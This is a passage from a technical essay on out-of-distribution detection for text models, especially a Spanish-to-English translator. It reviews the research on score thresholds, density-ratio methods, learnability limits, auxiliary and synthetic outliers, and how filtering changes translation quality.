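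The 7% figure needs some caution, because it conflicts with the AUROC of 0.86 that the paper reports for the same score and the same pair of datasets. If a detector catches 7% of OOD inputs at a false alarm rate of 20%, its detection rate is at most 7% at every lower false alarm rate and at most 100% at every higher one. The AUROC can therefore be no higher than:

0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.81

At least one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different setup. The results for the other changes of subject are also doubtful. By the same calculation, the four removal shares for this score allow an average AUROC of at most 0.86. The reported average is 0.85, which would require the detection rate to jump to almost 100% just past the threshold. The language results don't conflict in this way, and the low figures for German parliamentary text under other scores also suggest that the general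 pattern is real.

A miss isn't always harmful. The German translation model scored higher in BLEU on the medical text (52) than on its ordinary text (34), so rejecting the medical sentences might have deprived users of good translations.

Since the scores fail on different texts, a team could reject an input when either of two scores exceeds its own threshold. Setting each threshold for 10% false alarms keeps the combined rate at or below 20%. The divergence from uniform, which did well on Portuguese, and the Mahalanobis distance, which did well on medical text, would be a sensible pair. But each score would catch less at its stricter threshold. The combined detector also still accepts some set of inputs, so the argument about misses applies to it too.

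### The cost of keeping 99% of ordinary text

Darrin and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds that keep 99% of ID sentences. The table gives the average share of OOD text removed.

| Score | Language, 80% kept | Language, 99% kept | Domain, 80% kept | Domain, 99% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, from uniform | 83.2% | 34.5% | about 30% | 5.5% |
| Rényi, nearest reference | 57.0% | 10.5% | 63.1% | 26.5% |
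| Mahalanobis | 60.1% | 12.1% | 62.7% | 18.1% |
| Energy | 46.0% | 17.6% | 18.0% | 1.9% |

The stricter limit on false alarms changes which score is best. When the threshold kept 80% of in-distribution text, a Fisher–Rao version of the distance from uniform removed 69.3% of foreign-language text, less than the Rényi version. When the threshold kept 99%, the Fisher–Rao version removed 37.0%, slightly more than the Rényi version. The mixture of ID and OOD sentences seems to differ between the two sets of results, so small differences between them may mean little.

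The normal model predicts some of these falls quite well. If ID and OOD scores are normal with equal variances, a score that removes 83.2% of OOD text at 20% false alarms should remove about 30% at 1%. The predictions for the nearest-reference score and the Mahalanobis distance are 10% and 11%, also close to the reported results. But the prediction for energy is 6%, a third of the actual figure. Even where the model is accurate, it requires a known detection rate at one threshold, which can only be measured with OOD text.

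### Legal text that no score detected

The best-documented failure in translation is on legal text. Ren and colleagues tested nine scores on their English-to-French model, including perplexity, distances between internal vectors, two tools that estimate translation quality, and classifiers trained to separate the training text from general web text. On the legal test set, the AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511, so the best score was barely better than chance and most were worse than chance.

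The relative Mahalanobis distance on output vectors had the lowest AUROC, 0.355 on legal text, although it had reached 0.951 on text about information technology. If its scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 1.5% of the legal text. The AUROC may be below 0.5 because the score subtracts the distance from general web text, and legal prose may be even farther from that text than from the training data.

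Ren and colleagues looked for the cause by counting the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that each test set shared with the training data. The legal text had the highest overlap for single words, at 48.8%, and the second-highest overall. They suggest this overlap might contribute to the low AUROCs.

Shared words can't fully explain the results for scores based on internal vectors, but they raise the question of whether the legal text was OOD. It was labeled OOD because of the test set's name, and the model may have seen plenty of similar prose in training. If it had, accepting the text would be a miss only if the service is meant to handle just everyday English, and no score computed from the training data can show whether it is.

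### Low density depends on how the input is measured

A false alarm target alone doesn't determine which inputs to accept. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, a team gets 5% false alarms by rejecting everything above 1.645, everything outside ±1.96, or everything within 0.063 of zero. The third rule seems absurd because it rejects the most typical scores, but it meets the target as well as the others do. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many sets contain 95% of any such distribution, so choosing one as more reasonable than the rest requires another principle.

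The usual principle is to reject inputs where the ID density p(x) is low. The accepted inputs then form a density level set:

A = {x : p(x) > λ}

The team sets λ so that A contains 95% of the ID distribution. This choice is optimal under one condition. Let μ be a reference measure, meaning a way of measuring the size of a set of inputs, such as its volume or the number of texts in it. Suppose anomalies are uniform under μ, so that the chance of an anomaly landing in a set is proportional to the set's size. The argument then has three steps:

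1. The miss rate is proportional to μ(A), the size of the accepted set.
2. The best detector therefore uses the smallest set that contains 95% of the ID distribution.
3. To build the smallest set, start with the inputs of highest density, since they add the most ID probability for their size, and stop at 95%. The result is the level set.

Uniform anomalies are a poor model of the inputs a translator receives. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are random strings of word fragments. A detector that is optimal for uniform anomalies is therefore optimal for rejecting gibberish. Catalan makes up a negligible share of those texts, so the theorem implies almost nothing about detecting Catalan.

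The reference measure also changes when the team describes the same input differently. If f is an invertible function of a single number x, the density of f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, so the density falls wherever f spreads the values out. For example, the team could describe an input by its negative log-likelihood or by the exponential of that number, perplexity.

Suppose the negative log-likelihood of ordinary Spanish is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The team fits either the negative log-likelihood or the perplexity with a level set containing 95% of the Spanish. The negative log-likelihood of OOD inputs has the same standard deviation and a mean of either 1.5 or 4.5.

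| Density fitted to | Negative log-likelihoods accepted | Detection, OOD mean 1.5 | Detection, OOD mean 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.02 to 3.98 | 85% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 1.66 to 3.84 | 62% | 91% |

Both versions reject exactly 5% of the Spanish, and the Spanish data gives no reason to prefer either. A one-sided quantile threshold avoids this problem, because taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the scores. But a team that uses one has already assumed that strange inputs score high.

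Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for continuous inputs, even a perfect density model ranks inputs in a way that depends on how they are represented. An invertible change of representation can make the density uniform, so that no input has a lower density than any other. More generally, it can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The same problem affects typicality tests, which accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average rather than simply high.

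One of their examples is an image made mostly of nearly black pixels, with about one white pixel in a thousand. A person would call the white pixels anomalous, but the method flags a rare dark grey instead. The nearly black pixels are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. Something similar could happen with text if the Spanish logs contain a Catalan footer that one customer's software adds to every message. The footer may be rare, but its copies are almost identical, so they can have a high density.

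These proofs don't apply directly to text, which is discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that arbitrary choices such as tokenisation cause a similar problem. They concede that engineers rarely choose features to defeat a detector, so the theorems show that detectors can fail, but not how often. They recommend stating the assumptions about anomalies openly, for example by dividing p(x) by the density of a chosen background distribution. A change of representation affects both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. The background is the team's explicit guess at what anomalies look like.

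### What learning theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn the right detector from ID examples without such a guess. They consider a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions and a class of detectors the algorithm can choose from. OOD detection is learnable if, as the number of ID examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the class, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

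For a detector that only accepts or rejects, the error combines the two error rates, where w is the unknown share of OOD inputs in the traffic:

error = (1 − w) × false alarm rate + w × miss rate

The first theorem is that OOD detection isn't learnable if the family contains every possible pair and the class contains at least two different detectors. Learning fails because the distributions can overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either one. In the normal example with an OOD mean of 3, the threshold with the lowest error is 1.5 if half the traffic is OOD and about 3.0 if only 1% is. The Spanish sample is the same in both cases, so an algorithm given only that sample can't choose the best threshold in both.

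Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition that the lowest achievable error equal the weighted sum of the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, each minimised separately. Accepting everything gives no false alarms and rejecting everything gives no misses, so if the class of detectors includes both rules, the weighted sum is zero. The condition then requires a single detector that makes almost no errors, which is impossible when the distributions overlap.

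Removing the overlap doesn't fully solve the problem. A second theorem covers pairs that never produce the same input, and learning still fails under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one detector in the class rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

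Neural networks normally have a finite VC dimension, which usually makes ordinary supervised learning possible but isn't enough for out-of-distribution detection. A finite Spanish sample leaves gaps between its sentences, and a new input that falls into a gap could be either ordinary Spanish or something else. Similar theorems hold when AUROC replaces the error rate, so choosing γ isn't the only difficulty.

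Learning becomes possible again if the number of possible inputs is finite, ID and OOD inputs never overlap, and the class contains practically every possible detector. The algorithm can then accept every input that has appeared in the ID data and reject everything else, because with enough data every reasonably common ID input will have appeared. A translator with a length limit has a finite number of possible inputs, but 10^47 ten-token texts are far too many for this method to help. A detector that accepted only Spanish sentences it had already seen would reject almost every new one.

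A more useful result assumes bounded inputs and a finite number of possible ID distributions. OOD detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution that the family allows with that ID distribution.

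For example, suppose Spanish scores are always between 4 and 6, Catalan scores between 8 and 10, and repetitive spam scores between 0 and 2. A class of detectors that contains only upper thresholds fails the condition, because a threshold low enough to reject the spam also rejects all the Spanish. Allowing detectors to reject at both ends satisfies the condition, since a detector that accepts scores from 3 to 7 makes no errors. If the family also includes out-of-distribution text that scores 5, no rule based on this score can satisfy the condition.

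Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere, although detection can be learnable when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider existing theory highly pessimistic, given that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size needed can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability.

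This weakens the claim that learning from ID data is impossible in principle, but it may not help a team with a launch date. If the required sample size depends on unknown features of the problem, the team can't tell whether its 10,000 Spanish sentences are enough.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The best reply to all these results is that real shifts are not arbitrary. Customers send medical leaflets or text in Catalan or Portuguese, and only someone trying to evade the detector would pick sentences to fit inside the accepted set. The results for related languages support this reply, since the best score removed at least 75% of the text in each one when the threshold kept 80% of ordinary text. The support is weaker for changes of subject within one language, because legal and parliamentary text got past many detectors without anyone trying to fool them.

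A team that relies on this reply should say what it assumes about the shifts. A weak assumption is that OOD inputs exceed any given threshold at least as often as ID inputs do. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate then catches at least 5% of OOD inputs. A stronger assumption is that OOD scores are normal, with the same standard deviation as ID scores and a mean at least two standard deviations higher. The same threshold then catches at least 64%. The team can't confirm either assumption from Spanish scores.

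Another option is to limit how concentrated the OOD inputs can be. Suppose the team has a background sample of varied non-Spanish text, and assumes that no OOD input is more than c times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the background distribution. Adding up over all the accepted inputs gives:

miss rate ≤ c × share of the background that the detector accepts

If the detector accepts 1% of the background and c is 10, it misses at most 10% of the OOD inputs. The team can measure how much of the background the detector accepts, but has to assume the value of c.

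The bound is much weaker for a single language. If Catalan makes up 0.2% of the background, a text can be up to 500 times as likely in pure Catalan traffic as in the background. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% on Catalan, the detector would have to accept no more than 0.02% of the background, or one text in 5,000. A background with no Spanish in it gives no bound for Spanish medical text.

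## Replacing the missing out-of-distribution examples

A team that lacks OOD examples can build or test its detector with background text, outliers collected for training, text written by a language model, or unlabelled traffic that arrives after launch. Each substitute adds its own assumption about what OOD inputs will be like.

### Why a ratio score has a natural zero

Write p_in(x) for the density of ID inputs and p_bg(x) for the density of the background. The log-likelihood ratio compares them:

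a_LR(x) = log p_bg(x) − log p_in(x)

The score is positive when the background distribution fits the input better and zero when both distributions fit it equally well. If OOD inputs follow the background distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other score detects more of them at the same false alarm rate.

Zero is tempting as a threshold because it needs no calibration, but it is the best cut-off only in a special case. If w is again the share of OOD inputs in the traffic, an input is more likely to be OOD than ID when:

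a_LR(x) > log((1 − w)/w)

The right-hand side is zero only if half the traffic is OOD. If the share is 1%, the cut-off is log 99, or 4.6. Cutting at zero also treats both errors as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops by log 10, to 2.3.

Both densities also have to be accurate. A language model's log-probability for a text is a sum over tokens, so small errors add up. If the ID model underestimates the log-probability of ordinary Spanish by 0.02 per token, the score of a 500-token document is too high by 10, which is enough to reject it at a cut-off of 4.6.

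Even perfect densities don't tell the team what false alarm rate a zero cut-off will give. The ratio p_bg(x)/p_in(x) averages at most 1 over ID inputs, so for any c:

Pr(a_LR(x) > log c, given that x is ID) ≤ 1/c

With a cut-off of zero, c is 1 and the bound on false alarms is 100%, which is no limit at all. A cut-off of log 20, or about 3.0, would keep false alarms at or below 5%, but only if p_in is exactly right. A quantile of the calibration scores meets the same target without requiring p_in to be exact.

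The zero of the relative Mahalanobis distance is even harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues read a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. However, the density of a normal distribution also depends on how widely the data are spread, which the determinant |Σ| measures. Including that term gives:

a_LR = ½ × (RMD − log(|Σ₀|/|Σ|))

Here Σ₀ is the background covariance. In the earlier two-feature example, the variances were 1 and 1 for Spanish and 1 and 9 for the background, so the densities are equal at an RMD of log 9, or 2.2. The RMD is never negative there, so a threshold of zero would reject almost every Spanish sentence. If the features are normal, a threshold of 2.2 rejects 11.6% of the Spanish and misses 40% of text that follows the background distribution. In real data the two corpora also have different means, which lowers the ID scores, so nobody can predict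 how much Spanish a threshold of zero would reject.

The background can also serve as one class in a classifier. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate ID vectors from background vectors, using C4 for summaries and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, for translation. On the input vectors of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance. But it gave news from other publishers much the same scores as Reddit posts and chats, while the relative distance scored that news between the ID articles and the posts and chats. The relative distance may therefore be better for a service that needs to accept slightly unusual articles.

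For the output version of the relative distance, Ren and colleagues fitted the background to text the model generated from background inputs, so they didn't need human-written summaries of web pages. This also means the background contains the kinds of faulty output the model produces on unfamiliar text.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version

A team that has fine-tuned a language model already has two densities to compare. Zhang and colleagues use the fine-tuned model as p_in and the original pretrained model as p_bg. Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should make legal text more probable, so a text whose probability falls or barely rises may be out-of-distribution. The paper's main formula puts the pretrained model in the numerator, so a higher score means a more unusual input, though one sentence in the paper describes the inverse ratio.

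This choice assumes that OOD inputs are meaningful human language, which is much more realistic than assuming they are random strings of tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
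| Requests with 150 known purposes (CLINC150) | Requests with other purposes | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review sentences, and longer texts have lower likelihoods whatever they are about. Dividing the log-likelihood by length might have fixed much of the problem without a second model.

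The assumption fails for spam, shown in the last row. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages don't look like natural language to the pretrained model either. The 13-billion-parameter model did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.810. Fine-tuning the background model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000 with the smaller model, but this requires OOD examples.

Short questions caused a different failure. For MetaMath, the maths model, the ratio rated general-knowledge questions from two public collections, SQuAD (AUROC 0.214) and BoolQ (AUROC 0.130), as more normal than maths problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer and applied the ratio to that. The ratio can use either the probability of the answer alone or its probability given the question.

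| Model and OOD questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model, SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Maths model, BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Legal model, SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Legal model, BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |

Scoring the answer alone is the safest choice in the table because it never falls below 0.5. It did worse than scoring the answer given the question in the maths tests, although Zhang and colleagues say it consistently does best.

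Using the ratio on the source text of a Spanish-to-English translator would take extra work, because such a model normally computes the probability of its output, not its input. The team would need two versions of a separate language model, the original and one fine-tuned on accepted Spanish. The ratio might well flag Catalan if the pretrained model can model Catalan. It is less likely to flag medical Spanish, because fine-tuning on everyday Spanish could make medical Spanish more probable too. Zhang and colleagues did not test either case.

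### Training the detector on auxiliary outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses substitute examples during training. Its method, outlier exposure, trains the detector to score a large, varied set of auxiliary outliers higher than ID inputs. The assumption is that a boundary around the ID data that excludes these outliers will also exclude the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

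Hofmann and colleagues add outliers to AP-OOD, the attention-pooling method, without changing the text generator. The detector treats exp(−a_AP(x)) as the probability that a text is ID, where a_AP is the distance score defined earlier. Training minimises:

loss = (Σ_ID a_AP(x) − λ Σ_outliers log(1 − exp(−a_AP(x)))) / number of texts

The first sum pulls ID texts towards a distance of zero, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes outliers away. With λ = 1, an outlier at a distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the total, but one at a distance of 3 adds only 0.05.

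For summaries, Hofmann and colleagues trained with up to 10,000 outliers from C4, and detection improved as they added more. On Reddit posts and chats, AP-OOD and two of the three methods they compared it with were nearly perfect with as few as eight outliers. They could not compute the third, the relative Mahalanobis distance, with fewer than 1,024 outliers because the background covariance matrix had no inverse. For translation, they used 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl. The table gives the share of OOD texts that AP-OOD accepts when it uses input vectors and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts.

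| OOD text | No outliers in training | All outliers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 12.9% | 0.05% |
| Summaries: Newsroom | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Translation: Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Translation: subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Translation: information technology | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Translation: news from 2014 | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| Translation: medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Translation: legal | 89.2% | 95.9% |

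The averages fell from 4.67% to 0.11% for summaries and from 75.25% to 49.40% for translation. The summary results are impressive, but C4 is a broad web crawl and probably contains news from other publishers. If so, the detector had already trained on text similar to the CNN articles.

Medical and legal text became harder to detect when ParaCrawl supplied the outliers for training. Like AP-OOD, the other three methods trained with ParaCrawl accepted about 80% of the medical text and at least 95.9% of the legal text. The four methods trained without outliers accepted 62% to 69% of the medical text and 89% to 92% of the legal text. This suggests that the choice of outliers is the cause, rather than anything specific to AP-OOD. A detector that learns to recognise web text may ignore the features that distinguish a medical leaflet. AUROC alone would not have shown the problem for medical text,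 because it rose slightly, from 80.2% to 81.3%.

With outliers in training, the detector rejects 37% of the 2014 news instead of 5%. That counts as an improvement in the benchmark, but a service meant to translate news would reject more than a third of it.

Hofmann and colleagues warn that the boundary may not suit the task if the outliers differ from the strange inputs the model receives in use. They also note that large, varied collections aren't always available, for example when a translation model's source language has few speakers.

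### Outliers written by a language model

A language model can write outliers when no suitable collection exists. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to do this for text classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For far OOD text, such as maths problems when the ID data are public comments, ask the model to write a few seed examples. For near OOD text, use ID examples as the seeds.
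2. Show the model the seeds and ask for new texts of the required kind.
3. Remove invalid, repetitive, low-quality, very short and very long texts.
4. Train a detector on real ID data and the synthetic outliers. It can be a single layer on top of an existing model, or a new classifier with an extra "OOD" class.

Abbas and colleagues tested the extra-class version on public comments that a classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic, and on chatbot exchanges that it sorts into acceptable and unethical. The table gives the share of real OOD text that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID text. The no-outliers column shows the best of four existing scores, including MSP and energy.

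| ID data | OOD data | No outliers | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Public comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Public comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | under 0.1% |
| Public comments | Subtle hate speech | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
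| Chatbot exchanges | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Synthetic outliers worked as well as real ones for far OOD text but clearly worse for near OOD text. In every row, they worked much better than using no outliers. A smaller 8-billion-parameter generator also worked, though the share of film reviews accepted rose from 10.2% to 13.6%.

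In another test, Abbas and colleagues used a reward model, which scores chatbot answers during training. Its scores are reliable for general chat but not for maths and code. A small detector separated maths and code from general chat with 94.8% accuracy when they trained it on synthetic maths and code, and 95.2% when they trained it on real examples.

These tests weren't blind, because the prompts named the kind of text in the test set. The film-review test used a prompt for film reviews, so it measures how well the method detects a shift that the team has already thought of. Abbas and colleagues did test one kind of text that the prompts hadn't named. They trained a detector on synthetic hate speech and maths problems, and it detected every real programming problem at the same 95% threshold. That is encouraging, but programming problems look very different from public comments, so the result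 is weak evidence about unnamed near OOD text.

The extra class can also reduce performance on the main task. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on ID exchanges fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. A translator can avoid this if its detector is a separate model.

All of these tasks involve labelling or scoring existing text. Abbas and colleagues did not test translators or summarisers, changes of language, or scores computed from generated output. It is therefore unclear whether synthetic Catalan or synthetic medical leaflets would score like the real texts that customers send to the Spanish translator.

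If all the ID examples come from people and all the synthetic outliers come from a model, the detector may learn to recognise machine writing instead of OOD text. This didn't ruin the tests above, where most of the OOD text came from people. To guard against it, a team can have the same model paraphrase some Spanish training sentences and label the paraphrases as ID. For Catalan outliers, the team can have the model translate ID sentences, which keeps the subject and rough length the same and makes language the main difference.

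### What unlabelled traffic reveals

After launch, the translator receives real strange inputs, although nobody has labelled them. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, treat such traffic as a mixture of ID inputs and a share w of OOD inputs. If the false alarm rate is α and the detection rate is D, the share of traffic that the detector rejects is:

r = (1 − w) × α + w × D

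Since D can't exceed 1, this equation gives a lower bound on the OOD share:

w ≥ (r − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose the detector has a 5% false alarm rate but rejects 9% of live traffic. Then at least 0.04/0.95, or about 4.2%, of the traffic is OOD. The share is 8.9% if the detector catches half of the OOD inputs, and 80% if it catches a tenth of them. The rejection rate is 9% in all of these cases, so it can't be used alone to estimate the miss rate.

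The calculation requires ID traffic to have the same distribution as the calibration sample. If customers begin sending longer Spanish sentences and the detector wrongly rejects 9% of them, r is 9% and the formula still gives 4.2%, even though the traffic contains no OOD text.

Chance also affects the bound. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the actual false alarm rate could easily be 6.2%. If the 9% comes from 10,000 independent sentences, the long-run rejection rate could be as low as 8.5%. Using these two values lowers the bound to about 2.5%.

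An unusually low rejection rate can also be evidence of OOD inputs. D can't be negative, so w is at least 1 − r/α. In the earlier example where OOD scores cluster tightly around the Spanish mean, the detector catches only 0.05% of OOD inputs. If they make up 20% of traffic, the rejection rate falls from 5% to 4.0%, and the formula gives a lower bound of almost 20%. But a team with 999 calibration inputs couldn't rely on this result, because an actual false alarm rate of 4% is within the normal range for a 5% target.

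Blanchard and colleagues go further and use live traffic to train a detector. The team labels the ID sample as one class and all the live traffic as the other, then trains a classifier to separate them while limiting the false alarm rate. This works because of a simple relation between the densities:

p_live(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − w) + w × p_out(x)/p_in(x)

The left-hand side rises whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. For example, if w is 5%, an input 40 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one has a live ratio of 2.95, while an input equally likely under both has a ratio of 1. The best classifier for separating ID from live text is therefore also the best for separating ID from OOD text at the same false alarm rate. This holds for any w above zero, so the team doesn't need to know its value.

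This approach can find OOD inputs that look ordinary one at a time. A single Catalan sentence with a score typical of Spanish doesn't stand out, but thousands of them make scores in that range more common in live traffic than in the ID sample. This is consistent with the earlier argument that ID data alone can't guarantee any detection, because live traffic adds information about the OOD inputs.

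The method is less reliable when OOD inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an error in separating ID from live text can grow by a factor of 1/w when it carries over to the miss rate, where w is the OOD share of live text. If w is 1%, an error 0.1 percentage points above the best possible can add 10 points to the miss rate. The classifier will also learn to detect any change in ordinary Spanish since the team collected its ID sample. It learns only from OOD inputs that have already arrived in some number, so a detector trained on traffic containing Catalan may not recognise Galician next month.

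### Setting the threshold first and estimating misses afterwards

The substitutes are most useful for estimating misses, while the threshold itself should come from ID data. For the Spanish translator, a team could proceed as follows:

1. List the shifts it expects, such as Portuguese, Catalan, legal Spanish and medical Spanish, leaving out any that the service is meant to accept.
2. Collect examples of each. Real text is better than synthetic text where it exists, and public Catalan and Portuguese text is easy to find.
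3. Divide the list by kind of shift. For example, use Portuguese and legal text to train the detector and choose its settings, and hold out Catalan and medical text.
4. Fix the score and every setting, then compute γ from ID calibration inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Apply γ to the held-out kinds and report a separate miss rate for each. An average would hide a failure on medical text behind a good result on Catalan.
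6. Swap the kinds and repeat steps 3 to 5, to see whether the result depends on which ones the team held out.

Step 3 follows the earlier advice to tune on one shift and test on another. Suppose a detector trained on Portuguese catches 95% of new Portuguese sentences but only 60% of Catalan ones. The 60% is a better guide than the 95% to how it might handle Galician, but it is still a guess because Galician is a third language.

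A few hundred examples of each kind are enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the detector misses 60 of 300 independent Catalan sentences, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. That margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between the team's Catalan, which may come from news sites, and the hurried messages that customers send.

If the miss rates are too high, the team can try another score or add outliers to training, but it must then recompute γ on ID data. If the Catalan results influenced the change, the team also needs a new held-out kind of OOD text.

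## Judging the threshold by the text that gets through

A miss rate counts every OOD input that gets through, including those the translator handles well. Users care more about whether the translation is right. The model can handle both ordinary and unusual inputs well or badly, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | "La vida no es fácil" becomes "Life isn't easy" | "Dar gato por liebre", an idiom for cheating someone, becomes "Give cat for hare" |
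| Unusual input | A Spanish medical leaflet becomes accurate English | "Açò és un peix", Catalan for "This is a fish", becomes a long string of the letter A |

The fish example is a real output from Darrin and colleagues' tests, and the other three are illustrations. An OOD detector is meant to reject the bottom row, but the user wants to reject the right-hand column, so even a perfect detector would withhold the leaflet and return the mangled idiom.

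### Filtering usually raised translation quality

Darrin and colleagues measured how filtering affects translation quality. They set each threshold by their 80% rule, then compared the average BLEU of the remaining translations with the average before filtering. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in runs of up to four words, and it penalises translations that are too short.

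| Filter | BLEU, ID text | BLEU, OOD text | BLEU, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Rényi, from uniform | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Energy | 56.7 | 31.9 | 52.0 |
| Rényi, nearest reference | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 53.7 | 31.9 | 50.3 |
| MSP | 52.2 | 26.7 | about 46.5 |

The negative log-likelihood had the lowest AUROCs of these scores on changes of language and subject, but it gave the best mixed text. This can happen because a filter can raise the average quality of the mixed text either by removing a larger share of the OOD translations, which are worse on average, or by removing the worst translations within each group.

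The nearest-reference score improved the output almost entirely by removing a larger share of the OOD text than of the ID text. It raised the mixed average by 2.8 points, but the averages within the two groups by only 0.2 and 0.3. The log-likelihood raised both group averages by more than 4 points, so it would have improved the output even if it had removed equal shares of ID and OOD text. About a quarter of the mixed text was OOD, and a service with less OOD text would gain less from filtering it out.

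A filter can detect out-of-distribution text well and still lower the average quality of what gets through. Before filtering, Spanish medical text had an average BLEU of 59.4, compared with 59.6 for ordinary Spanish, so by this measure users didn't need protection from it. The nearest-reference score removed 95% of the medical text, discarding good translations and keeping some of the worst, so the remaining 5% averaged 14.9 points lower. The divergence from uniform removed only 20%, the same share it was set to remove from ordinary Spanish, and the average of the rest rose to 64.1.

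As with the legal text, the translator may have seen similar text in training. BLEU is also a limited guide to harm. The untranslated "Bon any nou!" scored higher (16.0) than the fluent but wrong "The one who's mindless, he'll steal" (12.2). A wrong dose in a medical leaflet might differ from the correct one by a single word and barely lower the score.

### Whether stranger inputs get worse translations

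A filter can improve quality on both ID and OOD text only if stranger inputs tend to get worse translations within each. Darrin and colleagues checked this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The table shows the correlations with BLEU from their main analysis and from a separate analysis of changes of subject.

| Score | ID, main | OOD, main | ID, subject | OOD, subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
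| Rényi, from uniform | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Rényi, nearest reference | −0.16 | −0.35 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Likelihood | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| MSP | +0.04 | −0.14 | +0.16 | +0.37 |

A useful correlation is negative for the two Rényi scores. It is positive in the likelihood row, which appears to use the likelihood itself instead of its negative. When the subject changed, the nearest-reference score had a correlation of +0.19, meaning that text that scored as more unusual tended to get slightly better translations. This fits the result on medical text.

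Darrin and colleagues warn against using likelihood because, they say, its relation to quality reverses on OOD text, but their evidence is mixed. In the main analysis, the correlation with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's vectors, goes from +0.25 on ID text to −0.23 on OOD text. But the correlation with BLEU only weakens, and it stays strong when the subject changes. The likelihood filter also raised the BLEU of OOD text by 4.2 points, which would be surprising if it mostly removed good translations.

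The poor result for MSP may come from a reversed sign, which would make the filter remove the most confident translations instead of the least confident. When the subject changed, the model's more confident translations tended to be better, so removing the least confident ones should have raised BLEU, but the MSP filter lowered it by 17.9 points on Spanish medical text. The shares removed also look reversed. MSP and likelihood use nearly the same probabilities, yet the likelihood filter removed 6% of the Spanish medical text and 74% of the Afrikaans, while the MSP filter removed 86% and 10%. I therefore wouldn't treat the experiment as strong evidence against MSP.

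### The price of rejecting a fifth of valid inputs

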